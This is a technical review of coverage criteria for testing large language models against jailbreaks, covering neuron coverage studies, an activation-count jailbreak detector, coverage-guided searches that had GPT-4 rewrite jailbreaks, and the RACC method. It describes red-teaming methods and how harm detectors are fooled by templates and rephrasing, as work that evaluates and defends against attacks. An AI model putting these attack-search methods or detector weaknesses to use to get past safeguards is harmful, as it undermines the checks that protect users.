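Most coverage criteria developed for image classifiers require too much computation for a large language model. K-multisection, boundary, strong activation and surprise coverage all require running the model on its training data. Storing the hidden states for 8,000 prompts took 5.2 terabytes, and Zhou and colleagues estimated that those prompts were 0.0002% of the training data. A criterion based on cause and effect between neurons took hundreds of times longer to compute than neuron coverage.

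That left neuron coverage, top-k neuron coverage, top-k patterns, NLC and TensorFuzz coverage. TensorFuzz coverage groups similar activations in a layer into clusters and counts the clusters. Like NLC, it has no maximum.

Neuron coverage also needed a different threshold for each model, from 0.1 for the smallest to 50 for the largest, because activation sizes differ so much between models. The researchers chose these values by experiment and advise looking at how coverage changes rather than at its exact value.

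### Adding paraphrases, refused requests and jailbreaks

Zhou and colleagues started the main experiment with a suite of 1,500 ordinary prompts from a public collection of instructions. They made three larger suites by adding 500 prompts of one kind: paraphrases written by GPT-4, harmful requests in plain wording, or jailbreaks that put such requests into attack templates. They made three more suites by replacing 500 of the ordinary prompts instead, which kept the total at 1,500.

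They ran all seven suites on OPT-125M, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Pythia-12B and Gemma-2-27B-it, all open-weight models from 2024 or earlier. OPT and Pythia have had no safety training. The table shows how much each addition raised coverage in the attention layers, averaged over the four models.

| Criterion | Paraphrases | Refused requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.2% | 6.2% | 15.2% |
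| Top-k neuron coverage | 7.5% | 11.3% | 17.4% |
| Top-k patterns | 33.0% | 24.6% | 33.0% |
| TensorFuzz coverage | 24.1% | 23.3% | 45.9% |
| NLC | 2.8% | 1.7% | 44.0% |

These are relative increases. In Llama-2, for example, jailbreaks raised neuron coverage by 18.9%, from about 51% of neurons to 61%. Suite size does not explain the difference, because replacing 500 ordinary prompts with jailbreaks raised neuron coverage by 10.7% on average, while replacing them with paraphrases lowered it by 4.0%.

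Top-k patterns couldn't distinguish paraphrases from jailbreaks because almost every prompt produced a new pattern. Even with k set to 1, the least sensitive setting, the 1,500 ordinary prompts produced exactly 1,500 patterns in the attention layers of OPT and Llama-2, so 500 more prompts could raise the count by at most 33.3%.

The refused requests added exactly 370 patterns in both models. The most likely reason is that about 130 of the 500 requests were repeats, since identical prompts produce identical activations. If so, that suite had fewer distinct prompts than the others, and the table understates how many patterns 500 distinct refused requests would add.

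NLC was much less consistent across models than neuron coverage. Jailbreaks raised NLC by 109% in OPT but by only 5% in Llama-2. Zhou and colleagues wanted a criterion that rises little with paraphrases, rises clearly with jailbreaks and behaves similarly across models. They concluded that neuron coverage and top-k neuron coverage came closest.

The effect was much weaker in the MLP layers, where jailbreaks raised neuron coverage by only 2.96%. Some models had little room for an increase. The ordinary prompts had already activated 93% of Pythia's MLP neurons, so no added prompts could have raised its coverage by more than about 7.5%. But Gemma's MLP coverage started at 52% and rose by only 1.5%, so a lack of room doesn't fully explain the weaker effect. In Llama-2's MLP layers, jailbreaks and refused requests raised coverage by almost the same amount.

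Zhou and colleagues also measured coverage over the next ten tokens, while the models were answering. In the three larger models, the gap between jailbreaks and paraphrases shrank. Zhou's team suggests that larger models give more varied answers, which makes the suites look more alike. But the result also fits a measure that depends mainly on the prompt. If coverage reflected harmful behavior, the gap should arguably be clearest while a model is producing a harmful answer, but it was largest before the answer began.

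### Unusual prompts or harmful behavior

The largest increase in attention-layer neuron coverage, 24%, was in Pythia, which has no safety training. This suggests that jailbreaks don't raise coverage by getting past safety training. Zhou and colleagues propose that different neurons handle different areas of knowledge, so harmful topics activate neurons that ordinary questions do not. They also acknowledge that in the models without safety training, jailbreaks may have raised coverage more than plain harmful requests did because of their unusual templates and instructions or their more varied outputs.

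The experiment lacks one group of prompts that would help decide between these explanations. The next table arranges the increases in neuron coverage by the content and form of the request.

| | Plain wording | Inside a jailbreak template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless question | 3.2% (paraphrases) | not measured |
| Harmful request | 6.2% | 15.2% |

Suppose a tester put 500 harmless questions into the same templates. If these prompts also raised coverage by about 15%, the templates would explain the result. If they raised it by only a few percent, harmful content would be a better explanation, at least in combination with a template. The tester should also compare successful jailbreaks with refused ones that use the same templates. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many of their 500 jailbreaks worked, so some of the increase may come from jailbreaks that failed.

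Chowdhury and colleagues built similar controls for a different purpose. They placed harmful requests and harmless counterparts at the same point in four role-play templates, including a military intelligence briefing and a historical case analysis. Each counterpart was meant to keep the topic and requested answer format but remove the harmful aim. Such counterparts need checking, since the researchers found one that was still harmful and one that was malformed, though excluding both pairs changed their main results by less than one percentage point.

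*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a detector trained to recognize plain harmful requests also flagged 78% of harmless prompts inside a jailbreak template. Once its training data included harmless prompts in templates, the detector flagged none of them and still caught every harmful request. The detector did not use neuron coverage, but the result shows how strongly a template can affect a measurement meant to track harm.

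Neuron coverage also depends on which prompts are already in the suite. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from harmful prompts instead of ordinary ones and found that adding harmless prompts raised neuron coverage more than adding successful jailbreaks did. Both experiments suggest that coverage rises most when a tester adds prompts unlike those already in the suite.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) separated novelty from failure more directly in *Antidote or Placebo?*, though on ordinary language tasks such as classifying news and judging whether a review is positive. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then changed characters or words in two ways to produce 5,000 altered texts that the model still got right and 5,000 that it got wrong.

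Adding either harmless alterations or failures raised most coverage scores, and the failures raised them by only 0.32% more on average. Most of the increase therefore came from adding new text, whether or not the model made a mistake. The difference was larger in some cases. For decoder-only models, which include most chatbots, neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 rose by 1.9 percentage points with harmless alterations and 4.1 with failures. So failures can raise coverage more than harmless alterations do, but a rise in coverage alone doesn't show that a suite has revealed any failures.

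Coverage was better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with suites made of many near-copies of a small sample, and coverage ranked the suites as expected in 26 of 33 cases. It also ranked suites correctly by the number and balance of their categories in 30 of 33 cases. Most exceptions involved NLC or a threshold so low that every suite had almost full coverage.

### Detecting jailbreaks from activation counts

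Zhou and colleagues used the difference in activations to build a jailbreak detector. For each prompt, they counted the active neurons in the attention layer of every block, which gave 12 counts for OPT-125M. They trained a small neural network to classify prompts from these counts, using 2,500 ordinary questions and 2,500 jailbreaks.

The detector averaged 93.61% accuracy across three models and six collections of prompts. Four of the collections contain only jailbreaks, and the average weights all six equally, so a detector that flagged every prompt would score 67%. The alternatives tested on Llama-2 scored between 48% and 77%.

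False alarms are a problem if most users ask ordinary questions. The detector wrongly flagged about 5% of general-knowledge questions for OPT, 9% for Llama-2 and 18% for Pythia, on a dataset it had not seen in training. It was trained to separate jailbreaks from plain, harmless questions, so these tests do not show how it would classify a harmless question in a jailbreak template.

Similar detectors have failed when researchers controlled for wording. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers on the last token's hidden state to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Their accuracy was above 98% on prompts from the same collections as the training data. When GPT-4o replaced the harmful content with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, the classifiers recognized only 8% to 37% of the new prompts as harmless. After GPT-4o rephrased these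 harmless prompts, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100% in the reported cases. The classifiers had largely learned how harmful requests are phrased. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

These classifiers used full hidden states and plain requests, not activation counts and jailbreaks, so Zhou and colleagues' detector may not have exactly the same weakness. It also caught 77% to 89% of jailbreaks with computer-generated endings, even though the researchers had removed all of them from the training data. A detector that recognized only familiar templates should have done worse, so this one must respond to something more general. That could be harmful content, but it could also be any unusual text.

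The detector classifies each prompt by how many neurons it activates, not which ones, so its accuracy is not evidence about the coverage of a test suite. If two prompts activate the same 1,000 neurons, the second has the same count as the first but adds nothing to coverage.

The researchers do use coverage to choose which tests to run first. They calculated how much one paraphrase adds, on average, to the coverage of the 1,500 ordinary prompts, and gave priority to any prompt that adds more than that. This correctly sorted 84% to 91% of 500 paraphrases and 500 jailbreaks, depending on the model. The paraphrases appear to be the same ones that set the threshold, so accuracy could be lower on new prompts.

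The method is also of limited help to a tester who already has a jailbreak suite, because the suite has no ordinary questions to filter out. The tester needs to know which jailbreaks are most likely to work, and Zhou and colleagues did not test whether coverage could rank successful jailbreaks above unsuccessful ones.

### Using coverage to search for failures

In a third application, Zhou and colleagues tested coverage as a guide for finding new jailbreaks. They started with five jailbreaks for Llama-2-7B-Chat and had GPT-4 rewrite them in five rounds, producing 250 new prompts in total. After each round, one search continued from the rewrites that raised coverage most, while the other continued from rewrites picked at random. The table shows the number of successful jailbreaks they report.

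| Round | Guided by coverage | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 11 | 2 |
| 3 | 19 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 9 |
| 5 | 32 | 12 |

This is the most direct evidence in the study that coverage can help find jailbreaks, and the final difference is large. But the guided search was already ahead 6 to 2 in the first round, before either search had chosen rewrites to continue from. Coverage cannot explain that lead, so it probably came from chance differences in GPT-4's rewrites.

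Zhou and colleagues don't make clear whether the figures are running totals or new successes in each round. If they are running totals, the guided search found 6, 5, 8, 5 and 8 jailbreaks in successive rounds, and choosing by coverage barely improved on its first round. If they count each round separately, the guided search's success rate rose from 12% to 64%. But the random search would also have improved sixfold, which would be surprising for random choice, so running totals are more plausible. Zhou and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it covers one model and five starting prompts.

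Xie, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LeCov*, had already tried using coverage to guide searches for other failures, untruthful and toxic answers. *LeCov* defines nine coverage criteria for language models. Four of them summarize the outputs of attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, and count how many sections of each summary's range the tests reach. Three count neurons that are highly active during the answer. Two measure how widely the model's uncertainty about its next token varies. Most of these criteria are measured over the model's whole answer, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured at a single token.

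The guided search changes a prompt at random, for example by replacing a word with a synonym, and keeps the new version to change further if it covers something earlier prompts did not. The researchers compared this with a search that decided at random which prompts to keep, and with two versions of AutoDAN, a tool that evolves jailbreaks. On Llama-2-7B, the coverage-guided searches caused failures in 76% of tests on average, compared with 57% for the other methods. On Vicuna, the figures were 49% and 43%.

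The random search is a useful control because it differs from the guided search only in how it chooses what to keep. However, some of the failures may not be model errors. The tool also deletes words and swaps their positions, which can change a question's meaning, so the model may have sensibly answered a different question. Ren and colleagues avoided word swaps in their own experiment for this reason.

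The search started from 1,000 texts and produced 10,000 altered ones for each method. Random changes caused 1,589 errors and changes guided by neuron coverage caused 1,604, a difference small enough to be chance. Boundary coverage and strong activation coverage each caused about 1,800. Keeping any text that raised coverage on at least one of the three criteria caused 2,045 errors, or 20.45% of the altered texts.

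Part of this gain may come from repeated changes rather than coverage. The guided search alters texts it has already altered, whereas the random method is described as changing only the originals. A text changed several times is more likely to cause an error. A random search that also kept altering its own results, as in LeCov, would show how much coverage contributed.

### What a stopping rule would need

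Zhou and colleagues activated 93% of Pythia's MLP neurons with 1,500 ordinary prompts. This set would have met a 90% coverage target even though it contained no jailbreaks.

Ren and colleagues' results show the same problem at full coverage. Their 5,000 original texts covered 100% of neurons in BERT, an older language model, at a threshold of 0.25. The model classified all of them correctly, yet small changes to similar texts produced 5,000 mistakes. In LeCov's experiments, 1,000 altered questions also covered 99.6% of neurons in Llama-2-7B by one criterion.

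To test coverage as a stopping rule, researchers could build two suites of the same size from the same kinds of jailbreaks, one with high coverage and one with low. They could then retrain a separate copy of a model on the failures found with each suite, and attack both copies with methods that neither suite used. If the copy from the high-coverage suite resisted more of the new attacks, that would be some evidence that coverage is informative about untested failures. None of these studies made this comparison.

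Testers could also count written software requirements instead of neurons, as Tambon and Chenouard do. They emphasize one requirement in a language model's input, and a test covers that requirement if the model's uncertainty about the test then falls by more than a set amount. If a requirement is uncovered, testers know what is missing, which they can't learn from an inactive neuron. Jailbreak testers could similarly list the rules a model should follow, though one test per rule would still prove little.

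## RACC: coverage of safety-related directions in a model's hidden states

Adding prompts unlike those already in a suite raises its neuron coverage, whether or not the new prompts are dangerous. Wei and colleagues designed RACC (Representation-Aware Coverage Criteria) to ignore most of that novelty. RACC measures coverage over directions in the model's hidden states instead of over neurons. Those directions come from a sample of harmful prompts, so what a suite can cover depends on that sample.

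### From 100 harmful prompts to 64 directions

A hidden state with several thousand numbers is a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in this space is a fixed mixture of the numbers, and each prompt has a position along it. The method has four steps:

1. Choose 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over a benchmark's harm categories. This is the calibration set.
2. Run them through the model and record the hidden states in four middle layers (15 to 18 of 32).
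3. In each layer, subtract the average hidden state and apply principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the prompts differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on. Keep the first 64.
4. Measure where each test prompt lies along each direction.

If h(x) is the hidden state for prompt x, μ₀ is the calibration average and vⱼ is the j-th direction, the position is

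fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ₀)

The researchers call this number a concept activation. They compute coverage in each layer separately and average the results.

Subtracting the average removes what all the harmful prompts have in common, so the 64 directions describe how those prompts differ from one another. The differences seem to be largely of topic. Wei and colleagues labeled five of the directions in Vicuna-7B as deception, workplace harassment, sexual content, weapons and self-harm, based on the prompts furthest along each. But the two prompts they give for sexual content only ask the model to explain a concept, so a prompt can evidently lie far along a direction because of its subject, even if its aim is harmless.

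### Six criteria

RACC consists of six criteria. Three of them treat the directions separately:

- Feature coverage is the share of directions on which at least one prompt exceeds a threshold ε, set to 5.
- Top-k feature coverage is the share of directions that rank among the k strongest for at least one prompt, with k = 2.
- Intensity coverage divides the range of each direction into ten bins and gives the share of bins that the prompts reach.

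The other three measure combinations. For two of them, the researchers first sort the calibration prompts into 32 clusters, averaging about three prompts each.

- Pairwise concept coverage is the share of pairs of directions on which a single prompt is high at once, with a lower threshold of 2.5.
- Cluster coverage is the share of clusters whose center is the nearest one to at least one test prompt.
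- Boundary coverage counts a cluster only if one of those prompts lies more than 8 units from the center.

For a suite T, n directions and M clusters, three of these are

feature coverage = |{j : fⱼ(x) > ε for some x ∈ T}| / n

pairwise coverage = |{(i, j) : i < j, fᵢ(x) > ε and fⱼ(x) > ε for some x ∈ T}| / (n(n − 1)/2)

cluster coverage = |{m : center m is the nearest to some x ∈ T}| / M

With 64 directions there are 2,016 pairs. A smaller example has three directions and three prompts:

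| Prompt | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 3 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 6 | −8 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Prompt A exceeds 5 on direction 1 and prompt B exceeds 5 on direction 2, so two of the three directions are covered and feature coverage is 67%. Only A exceeds 2.5 on two directions at once, so one of the three pairs is covered and pairwise coverage is 33%. Suppose there are four cluster centers, at (5, 5, 5), (5, −5, −5), (−5, 5, −5) and (−5, −5, 5). A and C are nearest to the first and B is nearest to the third, so two of the four clusters are covered and cluster coverage is 50%. A is 9.4 units from its nearest center, which covers the boundary of one cluster in four, so boundary coverage is 25%.

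For a given calibration set, these criteria are monotone, independent of order and capped at 100%, unlike NLC. Coverage still depends heavily on the thresholds. In one experiment on Vicuna-7B, the same suite covered 72% of directions with ε = 3 and 20% with ε = 8.

The formula's result also depends on an arbitrary sign. PCA determines the line along which prompts differ but not which end is positive, so software may return vⱼ or −vⱼ. Prompt B lies far along direction 3, at −8, but covers nothing there. If the software had returned the opposite sign, B would be at +8, and the same model and prompts would have 100% feature coverage and 67% pairwise coverage. Cluster coverage would not change, because the cluster centers would flip too.

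Taking absolute values would remove this problem, and the researchers may have done so. They describe fⱼ as a magnitude, and an automatic version of RACC sets its thresholds from absolute values. They also report a prompt that fell in the lowest intensity bin on all 64 directions, which makes sense if that bin means "close to zero" but would be very strange if it meant "far to the negative side". With absolute values, however, prompts at opposite ends of a direction cover the same item, although they may concern quite different harms.

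### Paraphrases, harmless prompts and jailbreaks

Wei and colleagues set out three principles for a coverage measure of jailbreak suites. Harmless prompts should add little, as should paraphrases of prompts already in the suite, and successful jailbreaks should add a lot. To test RACC, they started with a suite of plainly worded harmful requests and added the same number of prompts of one kind at a time: more plain harmful requests, paraphrases, ordinary instructions from a public collection, or jailbreaks that had worked. The added plain requests control for the increase in suite size. A good measure should rise more with jailbreaks than with plain requests, and more with plain requests than with paraphrases or harmless prompts.

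They ran the suites on Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, three older open-weight models. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench and from ORBench-Toxic, which has thousands of harmful prompts in ten categories. For comparison, they used the five neuron-level criteria that Zhou and colleagues found practical for language models. The table shows the increase over the starting suite, averaged over the three models and over the criteria in each group.

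| Added prompts | RACC, SORRY-Bench | Neuron-level, SORRY-Bench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron-level, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 5.82% | 8.75% | 11.02% | 7.90% |
| Paraphrases | 1.74% | 7.77% | 6.74% | 21.65% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.76% | 21.56% | 2.68% | 43.26% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.67% | 9.60% | 17.89% | 12.89% |

RACC's averages followed the expected order on both benchmarks. The neuron-level average rose most with harmless prompts, which are the least useful addition to a jailbreak suite. The same happened when the researchers replaced some of the original prompts without changing the suite's size. Harmless replacements raised the neuron-level average by 16.76% on SORRY-Bench and lowered RACC's by 4.90%.

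The size of the neuron-level increases means less than it seems to. Neuron coverage itself contributed almost nothing, because the starting suite already activated 99% to 100% of neurons, which left coverage little room to rise. The researchers used a threshold of 0.25 for all three models. Zhou and colleagues, who chose a threshold for the model, had measured about 51% neuron coverage in the attention layers of Llama-2, so a higher threshold might have made neuron coverage more informative here.

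Much of the 43.26% comes from large percentage changes in small numbers. On ORBench, for example, the count of top-k patterns in Llama-2 rose by 98%, but only from 3.5 to about 7. Still, on both benchmarks, harmless prompts raised all five neuron-level criteria more than jailbreaks did, so the direction of the result does not depend on one unusual criterion.

RACC follows the principle about paraphrases less closely. On ORBench, paraphrases of requests already in the suite added more than half as much coverage as new harmful requests did. On top-k feature coverage, they added slightly more than the new requests (15.36% against 15.19%).

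### Jailbreaks against plain harmful requests

RACC's advantage is small when comparing jailbreaks with plain requests, the comparison that matters most for a jailbreak tester. On SORRY-Bench, plain requests raised coverage about three-quarters as much as jailbreaks did. Feature coverage rose slightly less with jailbreaks (5.01%) than with plain requests (5.18%). On Vicuna-7B, four of the six criteria rose less with jailbreaks, and the overall increases were practically equal.

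Several of the RACC experiments vary one setting on Vicuna-7B and SORRY-Bench, and each includes results for the default settings. These default results should agree across experiments, apart from differences due to random sampling of prompts. The next table shows the average increase across RACC's six criteria.

| Default results from the experiment on | Plain requests | Paraphrases | Harmless prompts | Jailbreaks |
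|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three principles | 7.62% | 1.30% | 1.00% | 7.63% |
| Calibration size | 5.76% | 2.79% | 0.22% | 10.20% |
| Number of directions | 7.65% | 6.35% | 5.01% | 7.94% |
| Thresholds and other parameters | 7.51% | 1.62% | 1.32% | 4.53% |

Harmless prompts and paraphrases always added less coverage than new harmful requests did, though sometimes not much less. Jailbreaks added far more coverage than plain requests in one experiment, about the same in two, and far less in another. The differences between runs are as large as the effect the researchers want to measure.

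The last experiment tried three values of one parameter for each criterion on both benchmarks, for a total of 36 settings. Jailbreaks added less coverage than plain requests in 29 settings and more in only four. For the three criteria that treat directions separately, the published scores for Vicuna-7B show jailbreaks adding less in 15 of 18 settings, although Wei and colleagues write that jailbreaks consistently added more. The evidence that RACC gives little credit to harmless prompts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it rewards jailbreaks as such.

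Even a clear advantage for jailbreaks could come from the prompts' unusual form, because these suites again contain no harmless requests written in jailbreak templates.

Some of RACC's scores also reached their maximum. On ORBench, the starting suite for Qwen covered every direction and every pair of directions, so adding tests could not raise either score. A tester who stopped at 100% pairwise coverage would not have tried any jailbreaks. The thresholds were the same for all three models, and Qwen's hidden states probably vary over a wider range. The automatic version of RACC should reduce this problem because it sets the feature coverage threshold at the 90th percentile of the calibration activations.

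Pairwise coverage can be high for other reasons too. In a case study on Vicuna-7B, the prompt that scored highest on this criterion asks how the model protects user data from hackers. It exceeded the threshold on 24 directions, which covered 276 of the 2,016 pairs, or 14%, by itself. The researchers interpret the prompt as a mixture of data theft, deception and general harm. It comes from a benchmark of toxic prompts, but there is little reason to refuse it.

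### Smaller calibration sets and a larger model

The number of calibration prompts limits the number of directions. Once the average is subtracted, 100 prompts can differ along at most 99 independent directions, and ten along at most nine. With ten calibration prompts, jailbreaks raised RACC's average by 0.73%, less than paraphrases (0.96%) or plain requests (1.71%). The researchers conclude that ten are too few. With 20 or more prompts, the averages followed the expected order, and the gap between jailbreaks and plain requests grew from 0.9 percentage points with 20 prompts to 4.4 with 100.

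The number of directions made less difference. Jailbreaks had a higher average than plain requests whether the number was 16, 32, 64 or 128, although 100 calibration prompts cannot define 128 independent directions. Results were broadly similar across the four middle layers, with exceptions for some groups of criteria.

Wei and colleagues also repeated the main comparison on Vicuna-13B. Harmless prompts raised RACC's average by 0.14% on SORRY-Bench and 1.27% on ORBench, while they raised the neuron-level average by 29.35% and 14.22%. Jailbreaks raised RACC's average more than plain requests did on SORRY-Bench (5.88% versus 3.25%), but by nearly the same amount on ORBench (5.14% versus 5.04%).

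This is the largest model they tested, and they leave open whether RACC works on much larger ones. Computation should not be an obstacle, because RACC needs only one pass through the model for each prompt. Access is a harder problem, because a tester who can reach a model only through an online service cannot see its hidden states. Outside evaluators therefore could not use RACC on most commercial models without the developer's help.

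### Choosing which prompts to run

The researchers tried two practical uses of RACC. In the first, a tester has a large pool of candidate prompts, half of them new harmful requests and half paraphrases or harmless instructions, and wants to run the new requests first. The researchers divided the pool into batches and ranked the batches by how much each would add to the coverage of a fixed starting suite. In the first half of the RACC ranking, 70% of the prompts were new requests on SORRY-Bench and 67% on ORBench. In the first half of the neuron-level ranking, the figures were 25% and 38%, below the 50% expected from a random order. This fits the earlier result that harmless prompts raise neuron-level scores most.

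The second use comes closer to measuring whether coverage tracks successful jailbreaks. The aim was to pick out the successful attempts from a pool of jailbreak attempts on SORRY-Bench, 70% of which had failed. Each batch contained a single harm category. Halfway through the pool, rankings based on RACC had found 110 to 115 successful jailbreaks on average, depending on the criteria used, and had reached 37 or 38 of the 44 harm categories. The neuron-level ranking had found 89 and reached 33 categories.

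A random ranking would give an area under the curve of successes found of about 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. RACC averaged 0.663 overall, and the neuron-level average was 0.561. RACC therefore provides some information about which jailbreaks work, although on Llama-2 the ranking based on combinations of directions was hardly better than the neuron-level one, with 74 successes against 72 at the halfway point.

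The experiment does not show where that information comes from. If some kinds of attack succeed more often than others and also change the hidden states more, coverage will be higher for them without detecting success itself. For example, models could not decode many of SORRY-Bench's encoded prompts, so a measure that only separated ciphers from readable text would seem to predict which attacks fail. A stricter test would compare successful and failed prompts that use the same attack on the same harm category.

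### Harms that the calibration set leaves out

A calibration set can omit a kind of harm, just as a template list can omit a kind of jailbreak. Suppose a tester calibrates RACC without any prompts about self-harm. PCA still returns 64 directions, and the clustering still returns 32 clusters. A suite could cover all of them without including any prompts about self-harm, and the score would not reveal the omission.

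Wei and colleagues tested how strongly the calibration set affects the score. They split ORBench's ten categories into five pairs and calibrated RACC on one pair at a time. They then measured three suites of 100 prompts, each with two categories of harm. One suite included both calibration categories, one included only one of them, and one included neither. Compared with the suite that had both, RACC's average was 10% lower for the suite with one and 25% lower for the suite with neither. Cluster coverage fell by about 42% when there was no overlap.

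The researchers take this as good evidence that RACC measures specific harms rather than reacting to anything unusual, and it is. It also means that a suite full of harmful requests gets a low score if the calibration set doesn't cover those kinds of harm. A tester who used RACC to choose new prompts would tend to pass over such requests and select more of the kinds already in the calibration set.

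Within the calibrated harms, RACC is higher for more varied suites. Its average was 21% higher for suites with five kinds of harm than for suites with two, and 52% higher for suites with ten, while the neuron-level average hardly changed. When the prompts already have category labels, a tester can get much the same information by counting categories. RACC is more useful when the prompts have no labels or the labels are too broad. For example, the direction the researchers labeled deception grouped prompts from two of ORBench's categories.

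None of these experiments shows whether a suite with high RACC coverage finds more failures of kinds absent from the calibration prompts. In the main experiments, the calibration and test prompts were separate sets from the same benchmark, with the same categories and probably a similar style of wording.

Related work suggests that the directions may not carry over to another collection. Wang and colleagues, whose joint first author also led the work on RACC, tested their hidden-state classifiers on harmful prompts from two benchmarks not in the training data, HarmBench and AdvBench. Across seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, the classifiers detected only 0% to 43% of these prompts. On the collections used in training, a much simpler classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate, nearly as good as theirs.

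RACC uses PCA instead of training a classifier, so it may not fail in the same way. PCA keeps many directions and draws no boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. But those directions can still reflect the wording of the calibration prompts, because consistent differences in phrasing are part of the variation PCA is fitted to.

New attack methods pose a similar problem. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) describes classifiers that predict from hidden states whether a jailbreak will succeed. The researchers left each of the ten most successful attacks out of training in turn and tested the classifiers on it. Mean accuracy was typically under 70% and often worse than random guessing, though the classifiers did consistently better on a Mistral model without safety training. The researchers conclude that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt. If so, directions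 that describe one set of attacks may be of little use for measuring how well a suite covers new ones.

RACC's calibration prompts are plain requests without any attack, so its directions may depend less on particular jailbreak methods. Researchers could check this by leaving one harm category or one attack method out of calibration. They would build many suites of equal size, each with the same number of prompts of the omitted kind, and see whether suites with higher RACC coverage reveal more distinct failures among those prompts. If the numbers differed, a suite could find more failures just by testing for them more often.
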